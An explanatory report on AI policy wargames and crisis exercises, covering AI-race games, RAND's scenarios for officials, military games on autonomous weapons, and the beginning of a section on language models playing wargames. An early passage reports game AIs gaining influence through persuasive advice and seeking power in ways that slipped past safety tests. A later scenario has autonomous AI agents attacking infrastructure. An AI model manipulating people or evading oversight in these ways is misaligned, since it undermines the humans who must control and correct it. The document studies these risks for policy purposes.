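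In "Optimal China", conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's compute, and Taiwan suddenly became more valuable. If Taiwan's factories added 3% to the world's stock of AI chips each month, for example, and missiles destroyed three-quarters of the stock, the same output would add 12% a month to what was left. This matters for the argument about sabotage, because a strike meant to slow the race could give both sides a stronger reason to fight over the island.

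The AIs in that game took advantage of every conflict between the humans. They gained influence by giving persuasive advice even before they were superhuman, though Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. The American companies missed the problem in their safety tests because they looked for flagrant misbehaviour, while this AI sought power within certain ethical limits.

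### Animal advocates in Warsaw

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test whether their strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the exercise, which the organisers adapted from one by the AI Futures Project. Over four rounds and three hours, the players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein companies, campaigners, funders and the media.

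The game's scenario began in January 2029, under a Vance administration. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, and the domestic industry never recovered. Campaigners held large protests against Golden Wing in Africa, but people kept buying the chicken because it was cheap and available.

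Vegan employees at a major AI company then went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly. After the second round, American companies announced AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Campaigners and meat producers had started to agree on how to monitor the animals' welfare, but this work also slowed.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip export controls, and China signed a deal with the European Union for chip components. The two powers agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. China began to stockpile food, and by the last round a world war looked likely. As the danger grew, governments cared more about having enough food than about how farmers treated animals. (Alternative proteins did well outside the United States for the same reason.)

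The players had come to discuss animals, but their game ended close to a world war. One participant found it striking that both versions of the game had led to escalation between the United States and China. But the organisers had borrowed the exercise from people who expect an AI race, and had included export controls, a rival superpower and AGI in the game. Sentient Futures describes its starting scenario as an amateur forecast and says that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals. The Warsaw game is better evidence that few campaigners had planned for such a crisis than it is of how likely war is.

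### Do the rules cause the race?

All three games start from the assumption that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, and they put players in charge of governments and companies that already compete. They also compress long negotiations into minutes. In early versions of Intelligence Rising, a turn represented one or two years, so a team might have half an hour to agree on a treaty that real diplomats would spend years negotiating. When players race under these conditions, it is hard to tell how much of the racing is due to the players rather than the game's design.

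Intelligence Rising rewards progress. A team has to use all its talent every turn, so it cannot tell its researchers to stop. New models can bring more talent, and the winning conditions give no credit to a team that persuades everyone not to build transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so their finding that companies outpaced governments in most games partly reflects the design. TIME likewise wrote of the Paris session that the designers' belief in fast and dangerous AI was "baked into the game's rules".

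The winning conditions do not seem to fully explain why players pursue advanced technology, because players were already doing so before the designers formalised those conditions for the online version. Avin and colleagues reported in 2019 that in almost all games, players put all the resources they could into ever more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved destabilising. But the 2019 game already had the technology tree, and people who see a chart of undiscovered technologies naturally want to know what is at the end of it. Avin and colleagues also noticed that some players, overwhelmed by the number of research options, chose at random or aimed for a distant technology, which might look like ruthless ambition to an observer.

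Kwa's first game suggests that the roles also affect the outcome. The exercise usually ends in superintelligence, but these players paused AI development, and the obvious difference was that the American government in their game wanted a pause. In other games, the people playing presidents do what they think a president would do, and many of them learned about the AI race from the same articles and scenarios as the designers.

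The rules are realistic in rewarding progress, because AI companies that make progress do attract money and talent. A game that ignored this would understate the incentive to advance. But governments can also order a company to stop, and leaders can win elections by keeping the peace. The case for changing the rules is strongest where they leave out real rewards for restraint.

An experiment could separate the effect of the rules from that of the players. Organisers would randomly assign people from one pool to either the original game or a new version in which teams could leave talent idle and a lasting agreement would count as a win. The starting point, the roles and the odds of a misaligned AI would stay the same. Facilitators would need fixed rules for judging safety, or the new version might change their rulings as well as the players' choices. Someone who did not know which version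 a group had played would then decide from the record whether there had been a race, using a definition written in advance. A separate experiment could keep the rules fixed and change only the leaders' goals.

This would take a lot of games, because players react to each other and each game therefore counts as one result, however many people play. Suppose that 80% of games produce a race under the usual rules and 50% under the new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, organisers would need about 39 games of each version. At ten players a game, that is 780 people, each playing for most of an afternoon. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had tried hard to make the game much shorter and that "it just doesn't work". RAND has taken a smaller step by running one of its crisis scenarios four times with different participants, which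 gives some idea of how much the result depends on who is playing.

In 2023, Intelligence Rising added a policy tree based on research into how to govern advanced AI. The designers left the games that used it out of their study, but they may already have the data to compare them with games that didn't. If teams raced less with the policy tree, that would suggest that the game's rules affect how much teams race. The evidence would be weak, because players weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, and those who played after the release of ChatGPT may have taken AI more seriously from the start.

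## Crisis exercises for officials about advanced AI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American officials and have two hours to decide what to tell the President about a crisis. The players are usually all on the same side, whereas Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise set rival teams against each other.

RAND's researchers doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects could be huge and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through a series of emergencies. The exercises are meant to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

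### A two-hour meeting

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 players form the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players need not prepare or imitate the people who hold their posts in real life. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

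In the first turn, players receive intelligence reports and public news about the crisis, and an expert briefs them and answers questions. They discuss what the events mean, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, they receive more news, usually bad. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

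Notetakers record the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they thought somebody should have written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario.

The second turn follows the same script whatever the players recommended in the first. This makes sessions easier to compare, and facilitators don't have to decide whether a cyberattack or a treaty succeeds. But a group can recommend a reckless strike and never see the enemy respond. Under the Hoover Institution's definition, these exercises are not wargames because the players' choices do not affect what happens next.

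By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to its researcher Rich Girven. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Some games concern subjects other than war. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social upheaval, and in nearly every one players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers.

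### A Chinese bid for AGI

Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to the races in *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first learned from American intelligence that China had a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

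Players had to judge whether China could do it in a year and whether the American company had already done it, and they could not easily check either technical claim. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

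This supports Karl Mueller's view that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. All the players had the same briefing but drew opposite conclusions about how much risk to take with a nuclear power. Their beliefs may not have caused their recommendations, though, since a player who was already hawkish about China might find the idea of a lasting advantage more convincing. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups, chosen at random, that the government's best analysts expected any lead to disappear within a year.

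Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI lead would last. No test of the model could settle this, because much depends on how fast rivals could copy or steal it.

In Cyber Surprise, a scenario that RAND reported on in March 2026, China leads in AI, and American players have to consider whether to acquire the Chinese model or disrupt it. In most stories about the AI race, Beijing faces this choice, as when Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* decide to steal OpenBrain's weights. An American official who considers sabotage a reasonable response to a Chinese lead has to accept that a Chinese official could think the same about an American lead.

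### Deciding before anyone knows who attacked

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. RAND ran this scenario four times starting in the spring of 2025, and in every session the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

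| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What it would require of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join it, if possible |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads | To cooperate closely and at once |

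Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help shut down infected networks.

If the intelligence agencies put the chance that China was behind the attack at 60%, and the chance that a rogue AI was at 40%, a president who mobilised against China would have a 40% chance of threatening the country whose help America most needed. Waiting is also risky, because if the attacker is an AI, it is spreading in the meantime.

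The players therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines, and did not know which were most at risk. Fear of another attack also pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

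A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. In every session, players wanted to fight back, with options ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also agreed in every session that the response would require cooperation with other countries, including China. They wanted plans for working with foreign governments at short notice, and a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up and used before the emergency.

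But they also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the chaos, and they asked for ways to deter this. The two requests may conflict. If America sends ships towards Taiwan to discourage an invasion, Chinese officials on the other end of the back channel may reasonably question the ships' purpose.

The script identifies the attacker between the two turns. In a real crisis, the evidence might stay ambiguous for months, and each agency might have its own theory. The designers also chose the culprit to emphasise the loss of control over AI, because the potential harm was so large. For later sessions, they considered giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether better attribution changes players' decisions or only makes them more confident in those decisions.

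*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of another RAND scenario, with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players faced a related choice between restricting AI models and concentrating on the people who might misuse them. They also debated at what point America should threaten retaliation or carry it out. Restricting models would probably need China's agreement, since Chinese companies make some of the best ones. America could more easily act alone against dangerous actors, but one of them might be a foreign government.

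The United States and China have since begun to talk about AI. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the White House. Axios reported that the United States afterwards announced a channel for AI incidents, which is close to what the players had asked for in 2025. The channel would be most useful once both governments knew that neither had launched the attack. Until then, each would have to decide whether to believe the other's denial, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

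### Who the officials are

The four Robot Insurgency sessions had 50 players, 17 of whom were current or former government officials. Seven of those officials had been principals, the most senior rank. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. All the players in one session were current or former officials, and nine of the 12 in another were junior analysts.

RAND wanted a mixture of players because nobody knows what kind of expertise an AI crisis would require. But an analyst playing the Secretary of State has never had to call an ally in an emergency and has no department to protect. Smith and colleagues do not report the officials' answers separately, so it is unclear whether experience made players more cautious. They report how many sessions each point came up in, but in most cases not how many players agreed with it.

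Shamir, van Soest and colleagues have run this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their own country's cabinet. If RAND gave the same crisis to American and European groups, it could find out whether allies would want the same response from Washington, instead of relying on an American team's assumption that they would.

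Members of Congress also took part in a crisis exercise in July 2026, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the scenario, China cut off Taiwan while avoiding the word "blockade". Defense One (2026) reports that the lawmakers then heard that Chinese hackers were probably targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed intended to preserve access for later. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or make things worse. The organisers asked reporters to leave so that participants could speak freely.

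### The missing Chinese team

Whether moving troops would deter China depends on how Chinese leaders interpret the move, and American players can only guess at that. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a simulation from the 2010s with Chinese participants. During a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now in an ideal position to attack because it was harder to hit but could still launch its aircraft.

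If all the players had been American, they would probably have recorded the carrier's move as successful restraint. The case shows that an American team can be completely wrong about a signal even when it is confident. One case can't show how often such misunderstandings happen, and the Chinese participants may not have reacted as their government would.

Robot Insurgency would be a good scenario for a second team playing China's leaders. The attacks are worldwide, so they would presumably also be trying to explain deaths in their country, and they would suspect the United States. They might put their forces on alert in case of an American attack, just as the American players recommend mobilising in case China moves on Taiwan. Each government could take the other's precautions as evidence of guilt, and the two could come close to war over an attack that neither made. The present exercise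 leaves out this possibility, although it may be the most likely way for the crisis to end in war.

RAND could put a second group in another room to play the Chinese leadership, give it evidence pointing to Washington, and tell each group about the other's public moves before the second turn. But someone would have to adjudicate, and the session would no longer fit into two hours, so busy officials might not come. The one-sided version is probably good enough for finding gaps in American plans, which is RAND's stated purpose, but it is a poor guide to whether those plans would keep the peace.

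A simpler way to represent China is to ask players to reason from Beijing's point of view, as in an exercise on a war over Taiwan described in War on the Rocks. Most players had assumed beforehand that China would attack American forces, as it does in many American wargames. When they tried to reason as Beijing would, such an attack seemed to make little strategic sense. They debated two alternatives at length: a limited missile attack followed by an ultimatum, and a gradual escalation that left American forces alone. The change of perspective was clearly useful, though nobody can say whether the new guess was better than the old one.

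An AI agent played China in another exercise, CSIS's *Red Kraken*. It first disrupted the contractors that the American military relies on for transport and supplies. When the American side kept trying to defend everything, the agent attacked undefended software that forecast demand and scheduled cargo, so that the Americans would act on false information. An agent like this is useful for finding weaknesses, but much less useful for predicting whether Chinese leaders would order such an attack and risk the consequences.

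### When both sides can strike

RAND has also studied both sides of the race together. Its Breakwater game, published in April 2026, is about how the belief that AGI is near affects the risks governments take, including the risk of a preventive attack. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory, beginning with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but both countries choose sabotage.

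Some invented numbers show why. In each cell, the first figure is America's result and the second is China's:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| America cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| America sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, America gets 5 by sabotaging and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, America gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 2, when they could each have had 4 by cooperating.

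The RAND paper then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising. Repetition usually helps rivals cooperate, because a government that cheats this year can expect its rival to cheat next year.

That threat works only if next year matters. Suppose each side cooperates until the other sabotages it, and never cooperates again after that. Let q be the chance that the race is still going a year later, T the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival, R the reward when both cooperate, and P the reward when both sabotage. Cooperating is worth R / (1 − q) in total, while cheating is worth T now and P in every later year that the race lasts. Cooperation is at least as good if

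q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers in the table, q has to be at least 1/3, so the two countries could cooperate even if they thought the race would probably end within a year. Now suppose that sabotaging a cooperative rival lets a country build a wonder weapon first, which raises T from 5 to 20. Then q has to be at least 16/18, or 89%. If leaders think the race has more than an 11% chance of ending within a year, they will do better by cheating. So leaders might keep an agreement if they expected AGI in 20 years but break it if they expected AGI in two.

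A game with people on both sides can test this calculation's assumption that governments sabotage each other whenever they would gain from it. Some players might hold back because they fear war, and others might attack because they misread the other team.

The calculation also assumes that sabotage works. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, sabotaging a cooperative rival might be worth 3 instead of 5. Each country would then do best to cooperate if it expected the other to cooperate, and to sabotage otherwise.

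## Military wargames of AI and autonomous weapons

RAND's exercises for officials are about AI that might escape human control or determine which country dominates. In most military wargames, the AI is a weapon, a sensor or an adviser in a crisis over Taiwan or the Philippines. The players decide how much to let a machine do in a tense situation and how to respond after it makes a mistake, rather than whether to race for AGI.

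One fear behind these games is that an automated weapon will fire by accident and start a war. Another is that automated forces on both sides will react to each other too quickly for anyone to stop them. Karl Mueller's view that accidents start crises but not wars depends on somebody having time to decide what to do after the accident, and they may not have that time if the machines keep firing.

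### A destroyer opens fire

Jacquelyn Schneider's group at the Hoover Institution has for several years run a game about a Taiwan crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) reports on 214 players with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, mainly to compare them with language models. The players formed 48 teams, each acting as a committee of deputies from the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, joined by the commander of American forces in the region. The game has two turns of about an hour each (Hoover Institution, *US-PRC Maritime Crisis Game*, 2023).

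The game is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, and China has rehearsed an invasion. Boats of the Chinese maritime militia, a fishing fleet that works with the navy, crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and shoot at one of its helicopters. The American crews are overworked and losing track of what is around them. Their commander asks to switch on a new AI system that links the ships' defences, distinguishes friend from foe and picks targets. In fully automatic mode, the system makes the group 25–30% more effective in combat.

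The teams could let the system choose targets and fire, let it choose targets but leave the firing to people, or leave both to people. They could also order the ships to hold fire. The President wanted the teams to protect American lives first, protect the ships second, and avoid escalation third.

The organisers varied what they told the teams about the system. In some games it had assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time in tests, and in others only 70–85%. Some crews had trained on it under realistic stress, while others had mostly had computer-based lessons.

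In the second turn, the President has switched the system on, whatever the team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams then learn that China is claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and that Xi Jinping has said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to take the island. Other teams learn that China has condemned the shooting but called for calm and pulled its boats back.

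China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This fits Mueller's view, since the same accident led to different responses depending on what players thought China wanted. But the secret speech made China's intentions much clearer than they would be in a real crisis, when officials might see only the movements of the same ships and aircraft.

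The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of accuracy or training. If the teams were split evenly, each comparison had about 24 teams per group. If the true rates of choosing some option were 60% in one group and 40% in the other, a study of that size would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

Teams that acted aggressively in the first turn had a 94% chance of doing so in the second, compared with 65% for teams that began by trying to de-escalate. Lamparth and colleagues defined aggression broadly, including both gathering foreign intelligence and letting people choose the targets and fire. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

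China's moves in this game came from a script. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a version at George Mason University in December 2023 in which people played China and could respond. The human American team threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through a Chinese blockade. It also told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war, though it decided not to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu. China backed down. When a more cautious language model played the American side, China attacked the islands. This is weak evidence that toughness works, because it is one game and the players on the China team were Americans who had heard some of the other team's discussions.

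### How much a human check helps

In autumn 2025 the Vox journalist Joshua Keating played a later version of the Hoover game in Washington. As Keating (2026) recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the players were political staffers and China specialists, this time acting as the generals who advise Xi. The AI system now belonged to China and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's group switched it on but kept a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve each shot. Every group in the session insisted on this, however dangerous the crisis became.

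A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the crew. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with the island.

Neither version shows that human approval fails to prevent accidents, because the designers had decided in advance that one would happen. Some simple arithmetic is more informative. Suppose that the system assesses 200 incidents in three days, that its mistakes are independent of each other, and that an officer checks every assessment and catches nine mistakes in ten:

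| Accuracy of the system | Expected mistakes in 200 incidents | Chance of at least one mistake | Chance that at least one gets past the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 10 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | 18% |

Some of these mistakes would be missed threats rather than shots at harmless boats. Even so, with hundreds of boats around a fleet, a serious mistake was likely at either 85% or 95% accuracy, so players who cared little about the difference may have been right. At 99% accuracy, a human check makes a large difference.

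The assumption that humans would catch nine mistakes in ten may also be optimistic. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. An operator with a few seconds to decide may trust the machine, a tendency called automation bias. But in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted a warning system that had mistaken sunlight on clouds for American missiles.

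In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating mentions research in which West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less prone to automation bias than the general public. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, suggests studying such habits with wargames. The Hoover game is poorly suited to this because its players have an hour to discuss a general policy. A better test would give one person a long series of targets, a few of them wrong, and 20 seconds to approve or reject each one.

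### Escalation at machine speed

The main evidence about speed comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues studied how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

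Suppose one side's drone turns sharply to avoid a collision, and the other side's system classifies the turn as an attack and jams the drone. The first side's software treats the jamming as the start of a strike and fires at the jammer. Each step follows rules that people wrote, and the exchange might be over before an officer reads the first alert.

Keating cites Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who draws a comparison with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones lost almost 9% within minutes. It recovered in less than an hour. The sinking of a ship is much harder to reverse than a bad trade, so armed forces would need something like the automatic halts that stock exchanges use. But those halts work because they apply to everyone, whereas a fleet that stopped shooting while its enemy continued would be exposed.

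RAND describes its study as exploratory. The designers of such a game must decide how quickly the machines react and what they are allowed to do. Designers of games about smaller battles face the same difficulty. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include autonomous combat vehicles, and had to supply new rules and combat statistics themselves.

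The Hoover game does not test speed, because a committee meets only after one ship has fired and the shooting has stopped. Its results therefore cannot show that automated forces are safe, even if every team responds calmly.

People may also fail to notice that AI has made a crisis more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which the organisers randomly varied how advanced a rival's AI was, with no observable effect on the players' strategy. CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities probably will not change how risky leaders think a crisis is. But it warns that an attack on a rival's sensors could set off an automatic response, like that of the Soviet "dead hand" system for launching nuclear weapons. If CSIS is right on both points, leaders might keep handling crises as they always have even though their forces had become much harder to stop.

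### Who gets the blame

When an accident kills people, their country has to decide whether to believe it was an accident. An automated weapon could make that easier to believe, since nobody ordered the attack. It could also make it harder to believe, because any government can blame a computer and somebody chose to switch the system on.

The games provide little evidence about which is more likely. In the 2023 Hoover game, the players' own side had fired, and the organisers told them that the weapon had not performed as intended, so they knew it was an accident and only had to deal with the consequences. In Keating's game, the victims wanted revenge, but the designers had scripted that reaction.

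The closest real case that Keating discusses is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which involved no autonomous weapons. The US government said it was a mistake, and the bombing caused a diplomatic crisis but no war. Relations between the two countries were friendlier then and China's armed forces much weaker, so Keating worries that a similar incident could start a war today.

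A small change to the Hoover game could test whether people find it harder to forgive a machine than a person. The organisers could put players in charge of the country whose ship was hit, and tell half the teams that a nervous sailor had fired and the other half that an AI system had. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of dead and the wording of the apology. If the second group retaliated more often, that would suggest that they do. The organisers could then test whether players became more forgiving if the other side switched the system off or handed over its records.

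### Automation as a threat

Players seem to care whether a rival has set its systems to operate autonomously. In the RAND game, they changed the autonomy settings of their own systems to signal resolve. After the Hoover game, Keating likewise thought that people regard automation as an escalation in itself.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The reasoning goes back to the Cold War comparison of nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy doing the equivalent in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by telling Moscow that American ships would automatically fire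 on any vessel that crossed the blockade.

This could work, but a software setting is harder to see than a missing steering wheel. A government could announce that its fleet was on automatic while secretly keeping an override. A rival that suspected this might dismiss the threat as a bluff and discover too late that it was real. This is Fearon's problem of hidden information again, because the rival cannot verify that the fleet is really on automatic.

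The rival might also respond with a threat of its own. Keating asked a former head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, what he would do if North Korea fully automated its nuclear launches. The former commander doubted that North Korea would do this, but said that if it did, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture.

### Drones in a crisis

The RAND game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, probably because an attacker can expect a stronger response for killing sailors than for sinking a drone. But the study also found that an ally might not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Both findings could be true, since an ally could be satisfied with a large fleet of drones while an enemy thought it could safely shoot a few down.

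Drones can either calm a crisis or make one more likely. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran might have hesitated longer before shooting at a pilot. Whether drones reduce the risk of war depends on how many extra incidents they cause and how much less dangerous each one is.

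A tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution looked at collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed systems. Breaking Defense reports that the existing rules for ships and aircraft are ambiguous for drones or do not apply to them. The players concluded that America and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to adopt them or agreed to them and then ignored them.

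A drone that always turns the same way is easier for everyone to avoid, even a Chinese captain who has not agreed to any rules. But if American drones always gave way, China could exploit this by using militia boats to push them out of any area it wanted. The rules would have to include a point at which a drone stopped giving way and called a human.

Armed forces have gained a lot of experience with AI since the RAND game. Keating writes that the American system Maven has passed dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces, and that India and Pakistan both used AI-augmented weapons in their brief 2025 conflict. Schneider told him that her game had lately felt "a little bit less like science fiction". American planners want large numbers of cheap drones to help defend Taiwan, and the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) examines the role submarine drones could play.

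The war in Ukraine shows that an army can spend years using AI to find targets without setting off a nuclear war. The war is less useful for judging a standoff near Taiwan, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, and one more mistaken shot mattered less than it would between two navies that had not yet fired at each other. The United States and China have also never faced a rival with a comparable fleet of autonomous weapons.

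More capable AI could also cause escalation even if it made no mistakes. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that if America used AI so well that it could win a war over Taiwan quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately.

### A war that begins before the game does

The US Air Force's AFD35 wargame assumes that China has caught up with the United States or moved ahead. *Setting the Stage* (Singer and Cole, 2026) and its companion texts supply the background reading and injects as conversations between an officer called Josh Haup and a military chatbot.

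In 2030 Haup is drafting a speech for the head of the Air Force. The introduction says that the Air Force's present methods may no longer defeat China, that American territory is no longer safe, and that doctrine has to change. When Haup asks for an ending that promises American air superiority even near China, the chatbot replies that this contradicts the evidence and recommends a different ending.

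The next conversation takes place in 2035, three days before a war. China's armed forces have a "digital twin", a computer model that mirrors real forces and forecasts what they will do. It has predicted that America will attack first to defend the Philippines, and China misjudges this forecast, which leads to the war. The chatbot tells Haup that China can probably destroy 94% of American military assets and bases in the region within a day.

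The injects then follow the war:

| Day | What the players learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattacks close American airspace and wreck the software for moving troops |
| 5 | The damaged aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* is retreating towards Hawaii and cannot launch aircraft |
| 6 | China is expected to attack Guam within 24 hours, and the Air Force must plan to strike first |
| 11 | America has struck the Chinese mainland, and China has promised to retaliate against American territory |

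Players who receive both of the last two injects cannot keep the war away from the Chinese mainland. If they decide on day six to defend Guam without striking China, they learn on day eleven that America struck anyway. They also cannot question whether China would have these weapons by 2035. That is reasonable in a game meant to test whether Air Force doctrine holds up under very bad conditions, but it means that the 94% is the authors' assumption.

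The most interesting problem in AFD35 is whether to act on a forecast of an enemy attack, but the players do not get to decide this. China went to war because it trusted a forecast of an American attack. Six days later, American officers receive a forecast of a Chinese attack and an instruction to strike first. The chatbot's output on the first day warns that Chinese hackers may have corrupted its data. The players therefore have good reason to ask whether they are about to repeat China's mistake, but the inject requires them to plan the strike.

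Like Robot Insurgency, the game would reveal more with a second team. That team would play China's leaders and receive the digital twin's forecast without knowing whether it was right. This is worth trying, especially since Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) describes a real scare of this kind.

### What China's armed forces rehearse

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* reports that China's armed forces run wargames and increasingly use AI in them. It warns that America could fall behind because its experiments with AI in wargames are small and disconnected. Scale AI sells AI to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper's main proposal is still a good one: major American games that use AI should compare staffs with AI tools to staffs without them.

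Chinese military writers have repeatedly promised to keep people in charge. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports the armed forces' official newspaper's position that machines may sort data and draft options, but the final decision belongs to a human commander, who alone can bear responsibility for it.

The war in AFD35 could start without anyone breaking that rule. A Chinese commander could make the final decision and take full responsibility for it, but still be wrong because the decision relied on a machine's mistaken forecast.

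## Wargames played by language models

In AFD35, a chatbot briefs human officers, who make the decisions. Other researchers have let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions themselves. The models play presidents, generals or advisers in a crisis, and in some games they use nuclear weapons.

### How a model plays

The researcher gives the model a written brief that names the state the model leads, describes the crisis and lists what has happened so far. The model writes out its reasoning, then chooses a move from a menu or describes one in its own words. A program or a second model works out the results and adds them to the brief for the next turn.

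The main advantage of using language models is that researchers can repeat a game, which is rarely possible with human players. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, and the researcher can then change one sentence of the brief and run the whole set again.

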